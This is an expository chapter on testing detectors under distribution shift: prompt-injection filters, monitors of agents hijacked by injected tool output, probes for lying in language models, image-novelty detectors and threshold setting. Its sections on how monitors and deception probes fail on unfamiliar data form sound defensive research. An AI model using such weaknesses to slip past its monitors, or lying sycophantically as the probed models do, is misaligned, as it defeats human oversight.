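Prompt benchmarks have much the same structure. In the collection that Fomin used, six datasets are all malicious, five are all benign and six are mixed, after merging two that share a system prompt. A detector could identify each prompt's dataset perfectly and use only that dataset's share of malicious prompts as its score. Its accuracy would be about 90% and its AUROC about 0.97, given the sizes and shares that Fomin lists. An in-distribution AUROC on this benchmark should therefore be compared with 0.97 rather than the 0.5 of random guessing.

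### Leaving one dataset out

Leave-one-dataset-out testing repeats the split by dataset so that each of the K datasets serves once as the test set. In each round, the evaluator trains a classifier on the other K − 1 datasets and tests it on the held-out one, so each round is a small frozen-transfer test.

In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) checked whether this design predicts performance on a new source. Using 103,438 heart recordings from five sources, they set one source aside, estimated performance from the other four by both ordinary cross-validation and leave-one-source-out testing, and compared the estimates with the result on the fifth. Across four kinds of model, ordinary cross-validation overestimated AUROC, averaged across diagnoses, by 0.04 to 0.11. Leave-one-source-out testing had a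 mean error between −0.03 and +0.004, but its errors usually varied more between sources.

Fomin applied the design to 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The classifiers whose AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 were logistic regressions on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message. The table compares them with the same kind of classifier on three other language models. The in-distribution test was five-fold cross-validation.

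| Language model | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC with the dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Cross-validation gave no hint that the detectors on the two Qwen models would do so much worse than the others. Nor did the official test sets that come with six of the datasets, on which the Llama detector's AUROC was 0.997. For those six, Fomin also compared accuracy at a threshold of 0.5:

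| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | mixed | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | mixed | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | benign emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | mixed | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | mixed | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, and deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, so the small gap between its two accuracies is uncertain.

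Over all 17 held-out datasets, accuracy ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, to 99.6% on a set of ordinary instructions. Because of this spread, the average predicts accuracy on a new dataset only roughly. Fomin's 95% confidence interval for the pooled AUROC, 0.911 to 0.915, treats the prompts as the sample, but for a prediction about a new dataset, the sample is the 17 datasets. Their mean accuracy is 80.6%, with a standard error of about 4 points even if they are a random sample of possible future datasets.

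To find out whether the detectors could have used shortcuts, Fomin trained another classifier to predict which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the detectors, and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of mostly inactive and more interpretable features. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

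Fomin also measured how much each of these features depends on a single dataset. Let wⱼ be the coefficient of feature j in a detector trained on all the data, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its coefficient after training without dataset i. The feature's retention is

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

If a coefficient of 2.0 falls to 0.3 when one dataset is missing and stays near 2.0 otherwise, the retention is 0.15. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is at most 0.5. By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest coefficients (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it is 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. A feature that is a genuine sign of an attack can also have low retention. For example, a feature that responds to requests for a password would lose much of its coefficient without mosscap, the main source of such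 requests.

None of the seven remedies that Fomin tried closed the gap:

| Remedy | Change in held-out performance (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Training against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting examples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 |
| Weighting them by the inverse square root of that size | −0.5 |
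| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign examples | 0.0 |
| Deleting the shortcut features (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

Removing the directions that identify datasets lowered performance by 1.75 points overall, while removing 16 random directions lowered it by 0.02 points, so the directions that identify datasets also carry some information about attacks. The effect varied widely between datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset of email injections and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, a dataset of injections hidden in tool responses.

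### How much of the gap is shortcut learning?

One test is to delete the shortcut features and see whether performance on held-out datasets recovers. On Llama-3.1-8B, deleting all 14 changed the mean AUROC on mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin suggests that other features took their place, and does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. The X-ray evidence is stronger on this point, because DeGrave and colleagues altered a cue in the input and saw the prediction change.

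The gap also appears on mixed datasets, which contain both malicious and benign examples. Across five of them, accuracy fell by 12.5 points on average when the dataset was held out of training. A classifier can't determine the label just by recognising a mixed dataset, since the jayavibhav dataset, for instance, is half malicious. It could still use subtler shortcuts, because the malicious and benign examples in a mixed dataset may differ in format.

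Some held-out datasets may be harder than others. The detector's accuracy when the dataset is included in training helps to check this. On deepset, that accuracy was only 80.2%, so holding the dataset out does not cause most of the detector's errors on it. On jayavibhav and mosscap, it was above 94%, so those prompts are not hard for a detector trained on similar ones. Difficulty also depends on the language model. With InjecAgent held out, the detector on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, while the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

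A dataset may also be the only source of some kind of attack. Holding out mosscap removes nearly all the password extraction from training, along with that dataset's format. A similar dataset left in training can instead make the test easier. In Fomin's tests, accuracy on two sets of harmful requests was 71.1% with one held out at a time and 44.6% with both held out.

Different definitions of "malicious" are harder to rule out. In Fomin's benchmark, a plain request for harmful content counts as malicious, but the makers of an injection dataset could reasonably label the same request benign if it doesn't try to override any instructions. Training on that dataset would teach the detector both its format and its definition, so either could explain the fall from 94.5% to 69.1% on jayavibhav. DeGrave and colleagues tested the equivalent explanation for X-rays by counting an outside image as positive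 only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap persisted. Fomin reports no such test for prompts, but judges could relabel a sample of the errors on held-out datasets under one written definition and count how many disappear.

Part of the gap in AUROC could come from how the evaluator pools scores. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) point out that holding out an example leaves slightly fewer of its class in training, which tends to lower the score of a held-out positive and raise that of a held-out negative. On random data, where a fair AUROC is 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23 under leave-one-out testing. Holding out a whole dataset shifts the class balance further. Without mosscap, the malicious share of Fomin's training data falls from 47% to 41%, and without one of the largest benign datasets it rises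 to 52%. But Fomin gave the two classes equal total weight in training, which should cancel most of this effect.

Other choices inflate the held-out results. An audit found that 10.5% of the data were exact copies across datasets, all of them benign, so some held-out benign prompts also appeared in training. Fomin also chose which layer of the Gemma and Qwen models to use by its accuracy on the held-out datasets.

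Nobody yet knows what fraction of the gap comes from shortcuts. The detectors do much worse on unfamiliar datasets whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the datasets differ in what they count as an attack, the company has to decide what it wants to block before it trains on more data. If the training data lacks a kind of attack, the company should collect examples of it. If the detector relies on format, training on more varied formats would help most.

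### What an in-distribution test is good for

An in-distribution test checks whether a classifier can learn the task. If the classifier does badly on new examples from its training sources, the labels may be inconsistent, the input may lack the necessary information, or the training may have gone wrong. Testing it on other sources would then be premature.

Accuracy on data from the training sources is also the baseline for measuring later losses. The detector's held-out accuracy was 77.7% on deepset, 2.5 points below this baseline, and 69.1% on jayavibhav, 25.4 points below. More data like deepset would probably help little, while data like jayavibhav could help a lot. For a target outside the training pool, the baseline is the within-target control.

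Scores on new data can exceed the in-distribution score if the new data are easier, although King and colleagues describe their in-distribution score as a ceiling. Leinonen and colleagues trained models on one hospital source at a time, and some did better on a new source than in cross-validation on their training source.

The evaluator can also choose a split that resembles the intended use. A company that expects new customers but will keep the same product and message format should hold out customers. If it plans to connect the assistant to a new email system, it should hold out whole email systems, which requires data from several.

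## Testing an unchanged detector on new sources

A company about to connect its assistant to a new email system may have no labelled emails from it yet, so it has to choose a filter by test scores on familiar data. It can accept every filter doing somewhat worse on the new emails, as long as the filter that scored best on familiar data is still the best. Fomin's results for four detectors give some reason to doubt that rankings hold in this way. The detector based on Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest AUROC in cross-validation but the second highest on held-out datasets, though the cross-validation scores were so close that their order may mean little.

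A frozen-transfer test of several detectors shows whether they rank in the same order on the target as on the source. AUROC suits this comparison better than accuracy because it doesn't depend on the decision threshold.

### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence that the order carries over comes from image classification. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They measured each model's accuracy on unseen images from its training distribution and on images from a shifted one, and plotted one against the other. They also rescaled both accuracies with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. On many shifts the points then lay close to a straight line:

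Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ a·Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

The line explained 99.7% of the variance for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newer collection of similar images, and 98.4% for 162 satellite-image classifiers tested on images from later years. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

Suppose the company's filters follow such a line with a = 1 and b = −0.5. A filter with 90% accuracy on familiar prompts would have 78% on the new ones, and a filter with 95% would have 87%. Both filters would lose accuracy, but the better one's lead would grow from 5 percentage points to 9.

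*Effective robustness*, introduced in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), is a model's target accuracy minus the accuracy that this line predicts from its source accuracy. A filter with 80% accuracy on familiar prompts should reach 63% on the new ones, so if it reaches 70%, its effective robustness is 7 points. The company should still prefer the filter with 87%. As *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) notes, a model can have high effective robustness and low target accuracy.

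The measure also needs a source test that is equally close to every model's training data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that the original definition uses a single source test, and plots models trained on two image collections against a test from each collection. Comparing filters from different vendors raises the same problem, since each vendor has its own training data.

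Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why a line might appear. Inputs with label y = ±1 follow a normal distribution around yμ in a d-dimensional space, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with a weight vector θ of length 1 then has an accuracy of Φ(θ·μ/σ). The shift replaces μ with αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and σ with γσ. Substituting these gives

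Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ)·Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ)

Every classifier has the same slope, α/γ. The last term varies between classifiers, but it is small when d is large because a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed θ. In 10,000 dimensions, θ·Δ is typically about 0.01.

The argument assumes that Δ is independent of θ, and Miller and colleagues note that the linear relationship can fail if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction of the shift. Let α = γ = 1 and β = σ. A random shift leaves a classifier with 90% accuracy at about 90%. An adversary who sets Δ = −θ lowers its accuracy to 61%, but a classifier with weights orthogonal to θ loses no accuracy. The detector the adversary targets can therefore drop from most accurate to least accurate.

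### When the line bends or reverses

Miller and colleagues also found natural shifts where accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data did not follow a clear line. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on a new one, so a good score on familiar data could not be used to predict which model would work there.

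The relation can even be negative. Suppose most attacks in the company's training data are in capitals, while in the new email system the newsletters use capitals and the attacks don't. The more a filter relies on capitals, the better it does on the old data and the worse on the new. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, give a similar example with image backgrounds and list the patterns that an evaluator might see:

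| Source and target accuracy across models | Interpretation by Teney and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Rise together | The shift is mild |
| Similar on the source, very different on the target | Training doesn't determine which features a model uses |
| Vary on the source, low for all on the target | The shift is too severe for anything to transfer |
| Vary without a clear trend | Training leaves the features open, and the task is hard |
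| One rises as the other falls | Training rewards features that mislead on the target |

In an earlier large study, Wenzel and colleagues found every pattern in this table except the inverse one. Teney and colleagues think Wenzel's group missed it because of the models they chose. Teney's group retrained only the last layer of ten networks trained on Camelyon17, for between one and ten passes through the data. Within a single network, the versions that did better on the familiar hospitals tended to do worse on the new one. When they pooled the ten networks and kept only the versions with ten passes, the inverse trend vanished and the plot showed only a vertical band. They also found inverse relations to some extent on four of five other datasets.

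Average accuracy on the target data can also hide a large subset on which models with better source accuracy do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subsets using records of which models classified which target examples correctly. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 over all images but −0.60 on a subset containing 77% of them. For toxic comments, the closest of their datasets to a prompt filter's data, the correlation was negative on a subset containing about half of the target comments.

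These figures need care because a search for negative correlations will tend to find some. Salaudeen and colleagues picked each subset with one group of models and confirmed it with another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and on one dataset of drawings and photographs the search found only a small subset with a negative correlation. But they chose and tested the subsets on the same examples. A company may also never meet traffic that looks like such a subset, though an attacker could produce it on purpose by looking for inputs that the leading filter gets wrong.

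*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* draws the stronger conclusion that benchmarks showing the line mostly fail to change the misleading cues they are supposed to test. That seems a fair criticism of using them to show that a model ignores such cues. The line can still be useful to a company whose new customers write much like its old ones, though it is hard to know in advance that a shift is mild.

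Bad labels are one warning sign that a detector's accuracy on its original sources may not predict its accuracy on new ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which have no bearing on the label, can be enough to make the correlation between the two accuracies negative. Pooled prompt datasets may well have both problems, because their definitions and formats differ.

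### Detectors of hijacked agents

In Abbasi and colleagues' security tests from October 2026, an attacker hides a prompt injection in a tool's output, and the detector scores the record of the agent's tool calls after the session ends.

Five detectors were trained on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic sessions in email, banking, web, coding and medical work. The behavioural and combined detectors are logistic regressions, the sequence detector is a small recurrent network, and the step-embedding detector is a reimplementation of DriftNet, a published design. The evaluation also included AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to judge whether each action serves a goal the user didn't set. AlignmentCheck was not trained on AgentDrift.

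| Detector | What it reads | AUROC on AgentDrift | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Ten features, such as session length and variety of tools | 0.830 | 0.054 |
| Combined | The same features and a count of calls to each tool | 0.879 | 0.076 |
| Sequence | The same features and the order of the tool calls | 0.936 | 0.238 |
| Step-embedding | A numerical representation of each call and its result | 0.998 | above 0.9 |
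| Full-text | Words and word pairs in the whole record | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | The user's request and the agent's actions | 0.856 | 0.073 |

The trained detectors use a threshold that flags 80% of the training attacks, while AlignmentCheck uses its own yes-or-no decision. The step-embedding detector's precision can be calculated from its TPR of 0.796 and FPR of 0.001. The full-text detector flagged none of the 825 harmless sessions, but its true precision could still be as low as 0.77.

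At 2% prevalence, the combined detector raises about twelve false alerts for every correct one. It flags 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the same prevalence, its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives. The mix of harmless sessions in a benchmark can therefore change precision threefold even when the detector, threshold and prevalence are fixed.

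### When the tools are new

The company's agent will sooner or later use tools that didn't exist when the detector's makers collected their data. Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as

κ = (test calls to tools that occur in the benign training sessions) / (all test calls)

If the agent makes 1,000 calls and 480 of them go to tools from the training data, κ is 0.48. Ordinary group splits don't test the effect of a lower κ. When Abbasi and colleagues held out whole tasks, or the invented people and companies in the sessions, AUROC hardly changed, but κ stayed at 1 because the held-out sessions used the same tools.

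They then hid the names of a random share of AgentDrift's 103 tools at test time and left everything else alone:

| Tool coverage | AUROC of the behavioural detector | AUROC of the combined detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0.830 | 0.879 |
| 0.775 | 0.830 | 0.853 |
| 0.483 | 0.830 | 0.825 |
| 0.225 | 0.830 | 0.800 |
| 0.000 | 0.830 | 0.787 |

The behavioural detector doesn't use tool names, so its AUROC stays the same as more calls go to unknown tools. The sequence detector's AUROC falls from 0.936 to 0.674. By the time half the calls go to unknown tools, the combined detector no longer outperforms the behavioural detector, and the sequence detector has fallen behind the combined one. When no tools are known, the behavioural detector ranks first, the combined detector second and the sequence detector last, which reverses their original order.

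Hiding names is an artificial change, so Abbasi and colleagues also held out one domain at a time, with all its tools. In all five held-out domains, the behavioural detector ranked above the combined detector, which ranked above the sequence detector. This ordering could partly reflect weaknesses the detectors already had in a domain. Under a stricter rule, they counted a reversal only if the detector that fell behind had clearly led in the same domain before its tools were held out. They found three such reversals between the behavioural and combined detectors and four between the combined and sequence detectors.

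It may seem odd that extra information makes a detector worse than one that never had it. The combined detector computes

score = w_A·z_A + w_B·z_B + b

where z_A holds the tool counts and z_B the behavioural features, both standardised. If a session contains only unknown tools, all its counts are zero. Every such session then has the same z_A, and the tool term adds the same constant to every score. The order of the sessions depends only on w_B, and the training procedure chose w_B to work together with the tool counts. Suppose that attacks in training usually involve a payment tool and also run long. The combined detector can put most of its weight on the payment tool and hardly any on length, whereas the behavioural detector has to learn how much length matters. When the payment tool has a new name, the combined detector is left with weights that were never meant to do the job alone.

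The sequence detector has a similar fault. It represents each tool as a learned vector and reserves one vector for unknown tools, but no training session contains an unknown tool, so the network never learns how to use that vector. In held-out domains, this part of the network contributed on average 6.5 more to the log-odds scores of harmless sessions than it did for harmless training sessions, compared with 0.5 more when the tools were familiar. The full-text and step-embedding detectors have no such untrained input, and their AUROC stayed above 0.90 in every held-out domain.

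Dropout, which hides some inputs at random during training, largely fixes the fault. Abbasi and colleagues trained the sequence detector with each tool replaced by the unknown-tool marker 20% of the time. Its AUROC at zero coverage rose from 0.674 to 0.794, with no loss on familiar tools, and its reversals in the held-out domains disappeared. For the combined detector, they added a copy of the training data without tool counts. It then ranked sessions in held-out domains almost exactly as the behavioural detector did, which is about the best one can expect when tool counts are uninformative.

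AgentDrift is an extreme case because no tool occurs in more than one domain. When Abbasi and colleagues held out groups of tasks from recorded runs of real agents, the combined detector did not consistently perform worse than the behavioural one. The behavioural detector's steady AUROC is also less reassuring than it looks, because much of it depends on a cue that an attacker can influence.

### From one benchmark to another

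Those recorded runs come from AgentDojo, which differs from AgentDrift in much more than its tools. After filtering, Abbasi and colleagues had 2,294 sessions with a successful attack and 392 benign sessions, from five language models. Only 7.5% of the tool calls went to tools that appeared in the AgentDrift detectors' training data. As a within-target control, they trained the same five kinds of detector on AgentDojo and tested them on user tasks left out of training.

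| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step-embedding | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Full-text | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the transferred detectors did detectably better than chance, including the two that were almost perfect on AgentDrift. But the controls, which were trained on the target, ranked in the same order as the detectors had on AgentDrift. For this pair of benchmarks, the AgentDrift results correctly predicted how the five methods would rank after retraining, but did not help in choosing a trained detector to use unchanged.

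The full-text detector could learn either benchmark from surface wording that is no help with the other. AgentDrift uses different templates for different kinds of session, and the token "2026" occurs in 74% of its benign training sessions but only 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases occur in 99.6% of the compromised sessions and in no benign one. A rule that only looks for those phrases has an AUROC of 0.998.

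AlignmentCheck did transfer well, with an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. That fits the idea that judging actions against the user's request is closer to the real task. However, Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo, so the result may overstate how well it transfers. Its alerts still weren't usable. At 2% prevalence, its precision was 0.096 with Llama as the underlying model, while with Claude Sonnet 5.5 it was 0.320 on AgentDojo and 0.054 on AgentDrift.

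### Three causes of a failed transfer

A transfer AUROC near 0.5 could mean that the detector's features are weak, that the features are useful but the detector weights them wrongly for the target, or that the target is hard for any detector. The within-target control helps to tell these apart, because it keeps the features and learns new weights from the target. An evaluator who also trains detectors with other features on the target can read the results as follows:

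| Same features, trained on the target | Other features, trained on the target | Likely cause of the failed transfer | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good or poor | Useful features with the wrong weights | Refit with data from the target |
| Poor | Good | Weak features | Give the detector other information |
| Poor | Poor | A hard target | Check the labels and what the records contain |

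Abbasi and colleagues counted a control as good if its AUROC was at least 0.80 and it met some further conditions. By their rule, the sequence, step-embedding and full-text detectors had useful features with the wrong weights. The behavioural detector had weak features for this target, since it reached only 0.741 on sessions where other detectors did far better. The combined detector fell 0.003 short of the threshold but met it when they removed 65 doubtful benign sessions, so its diagnosis depends on where the threshold is set.

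A high control score also doesn't prove that the features capture anything about hijacking, since the full-text control presumably reached 0.996 by learning the fixed phrases. The choice of split matters as much for the control as for any in-distribution test. When Abbasi and colleagues held out the attackers' goals instead of the users' tasks, the control scores for the behavioural, combined and sequence detectors fell to between 0.645 and 0.719, and none of the three would have passed.

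The control also cannot distinguish wrong weights from a changed definition of a compromised session. AgentDojo counts some sessions as compromised because the user's task failed, and a detector trained on it will learn that definition. Adding 4,987 unsuccessful attacks to the harmless sessions raised the transfer AUROC to between 0.57 and 0.65, because the AgentDrift detectors gave these attacks lower scores than benign sessions. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that their data cannot show which difference between the benchmarks causes the failure. Identifying the cause would require pairs of benchmarks that differ in only one respect.

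### Truthfulness probes

Probes for lying show more clearly how a detector's weights can be wrong. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a language model's internal activations. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to separate true from false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They added two kinds of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie.

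Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also worked on the other four, but their AUROC averaged only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. This is well below chance, so the probe detects a relevant difference but scores it in the wrong direction. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of about 0.72.

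A single probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on all of them. One set of weights can therefore work for every dataset, although training on a single dataset fails to find it. A within-target control would not establish this, because it shows only that each dataset has some weights that work. But the joint probe was trained on examples of every kind of lie it was tested on, so its success is little evidence that it would detect a kind missing from the training data. Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may still evade broadly trained detectors.

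They could also predict transfer almost perfectly from the probes' weights. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, and test data with covariance Σ, they computed

similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

This similarity accounts for 98% of the variance in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine between the weights. The close fit is less surprising given that the formula is the same as that for the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a transferred probe does well if it scores the target data much as the target's own probe does. The similarity is more useful for explaining a failed transfer than for predicting one, because training the second probe requires labelled target data, which an evaluator could use to measure the AUROC directly.

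Transfer can also change when the developer retrains the language model. Probes trained on four of the kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama-70B, but 0.62 in the version trained as a chat assistant. A company whose filter uses its model's activations should repeat the transfer test after every model update.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found the same pattern with a probe for deceptive intent on Gemma 2 9B. Its AUROC was 0.374 on one set of questions where the model has a reason to contradict what it knows, while probes trained on the target data reached at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. The researchers also trained probes with many pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, some aimed at specific types of deception. When they chose the best of these targeted probes for each dataset, the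 mean AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.797, but they made that choice using results on the same datasets. A single probe, chosen with 50 labelled examples from each of three datasets, reached 0.721, which is closer to what a user could expect without knowing the type of deception in advance.

### Detectors of unfamiliar images

In all these cases, a detector could fail because it had learned the wrong weights. But the ranking can change even when there are no weights to learn, as it does with some out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs that don't belong to any familiar class. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such detectors on top of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Most of them are fixed formulas applied to CLIP's scores for an image and a list of class names.

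The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that four of the detectors accept as familiar when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar images. Lower percentages are better.

| Familiar images | MCM | MaxLogit | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K (1,000 varied classes) | 61 | 75 | 96 | 47 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 23 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 98 | 61 | 0 | 38 |
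| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 83 | 65 | 39 | 89 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 32 | 24 | 0 | 70 |
| Mean over 16 datasets | 55.8 | 51.3 | 34.9 | 36.5 |
| Worst of 16 datasets | 98 | 100 | 96 | 89 |

Researchers mostly compare these detectors on ImageNet. Those results alone would lead someone to choose NegLabel and reject Mahalanobis, even though Mahalanobis has the best mean over all 16 datasets. Mahalanobis needs a sample of familiar images to fit its statistics, so its comparison with the other detectors isn't quite even. Each of the seven detectors lets through more than 80% of unfamiliar images on at least one dataset.

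De la Jara and colleagues trace much of this to two properties of the match scores. *Level* is the highest score, and *sharpness* is the highest score minus the mean. An image with scores of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 for three classes has the same sharpness as one with 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, but a higher level. MaxLogit uses the level. MCM passes the scores through a softmax, which gives the same result if every score rises by the same amount, so MCM's output doesn't depend on the level. MaxLogit does better on the bird images, where level separates familiar from unfamiliar images almost perfectly. MCM does better on ImageNet, where sharpness is more informative.

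The best detector also depends on the underlying model. When De la Jara and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other vision-language models, the best of five detectors changed with the model in 7 of 13 settings. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 ImageNet classifiers trained with different methods. Up to the accuracy of a standard network, about 76%, more accurate classifiers tended to be better at spotting unfamiliar images (rank correlation 0.38). Above that, the correlation was very slightly negative (−0.08), so higher accuracy no longer predicted better detection.

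One response is to combine detectors so that the choice of detector matters less. De la Jara and colleagues convert the original score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among familiar images and use the lowest of the three, so an image has to look normal on all three measures. On five benchmark tasks, this reduced the gap between the best and worst of five detectors from 29.9 points to 3.3. However, they had developed the method on the same tasks. When they applied it to MCM on the two other models without further tuning, average performance improved on both models but fell on five of the ten individual tasks.

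## What happens to a fixed threshold when the data change

After choosing a filter, a company still has to set its threshold, usually before the filter runs on real traffic. AUROC can't help with that because it doesn't depend on the threshold. A filter may rank attacks above benign prompts just as well on new data as on old, yet start to block a quarter of honest users because all the scores have risen above where they were when the threshold was set.

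### Setting a threshold from benign scores

The usual method needs no attacks. The company collects n benign prompts, called the calibration set, and picks a threshold that only a small share α of their scores exceed. Tehabsim and colleagues write this as

τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C})

where C is the calibration set and Q₁₋α is the value below which a share 1 − α of the scores lie. The share α is the false-positive budget. The company learns the TPR only afterwards, by testing the filter on attacks.

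Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0, attack scores follow one with mean 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. With a budget of 5%, the threshold is 1.645. The company then connects a new source of text, and every score moves by the same amount:

| | Mean benign score | Mean attack score | AUROC | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0 | 3 | 0.983 | 5% | 91% |
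| Target, scores up by 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.983 | 26% | 99% |
| Target, scores down by 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.983 | 0.4% | 64% |

A company that monitors only false alarms would mistake the fall in scores for an improvement, even though the filter now misses four times as many attacks. AUROC stays the same because benign and attack scores shift by the same amount. If only the benign scores rose by 1, the FPR would still be 26%, but AUROC would drop to 0.921.

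When scores rise by δ, the FPR becomes 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − δ). The relative increase is larger for stricter budgets. A rise of 1 multiplies the FPR by about nine with a budget of 1% and by about five with a budget of 5%. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern for a detector of adversarial images (images altered slightly to make a classifier err). Heavy random noise on benign images raised the FPR from 5% to 17.5% at one threshold and from 1% to 12.4% at a stricter one.

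### How many benign prompts a threshold needs

Even without any shift, a threshold from a small calibration set can be badly off. Let F be the cumulative distribution of benign scores. A threshold τ has a true FPR of 1 − F(τ). If scores are continuous, the value of 1 − F(s(x)) for a random benign prompt x is uniform between 0 and 1, since it is just the share of benign prompts that outscore x. So if the company uses the m-th largest of n independent benign scores as its threshold, the true FPR is the m-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers. It is at most p exactly when at least m of those numbers are at most p:

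P(FPR ≤ p) = Σⱼ₌ₘⁿ C(n, j)·pʲ·(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

If the threshold is the m-th largest of n benign scores, the true FPR follows a Beta(m, n + 1 − m) distribution with mean m/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the score distribution F. With ten benign prompts and the largest score as the threshold, the expected FPR is 1/11, or about 9%, even though none of the ten prompts exceeded the threshold. The chance that the true FPR is above 20% is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

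The mean also holds under exchangeability, a weaker condition than independence, which means that every order of the calibration prompts and a new benign prompt is equally likely. The new prompt's score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so it exceeds the m-th largest calibration score with probability m/(n + 1). Even with m = 1, keeping this probability at or below 1% requires at least 99 calibration prompts. With fewer, the rule that Yun and colleagues use sets the threshold to infinity, so the detector flags nothing.

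A guarantee of this kind holds on average over many calibration sets, and a company has only one. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and chose the lowest threshold in each that flagged at most 5% of the benign examples. Only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. They propose choosing the lowest threshold whose chance of exceeding the budget is at most some small δ. For the m-th largest score, that chance is

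P(FPR > α) = Σⱼ₌₀ᵐ⁻¹ C(n, j)·αʲ·(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ

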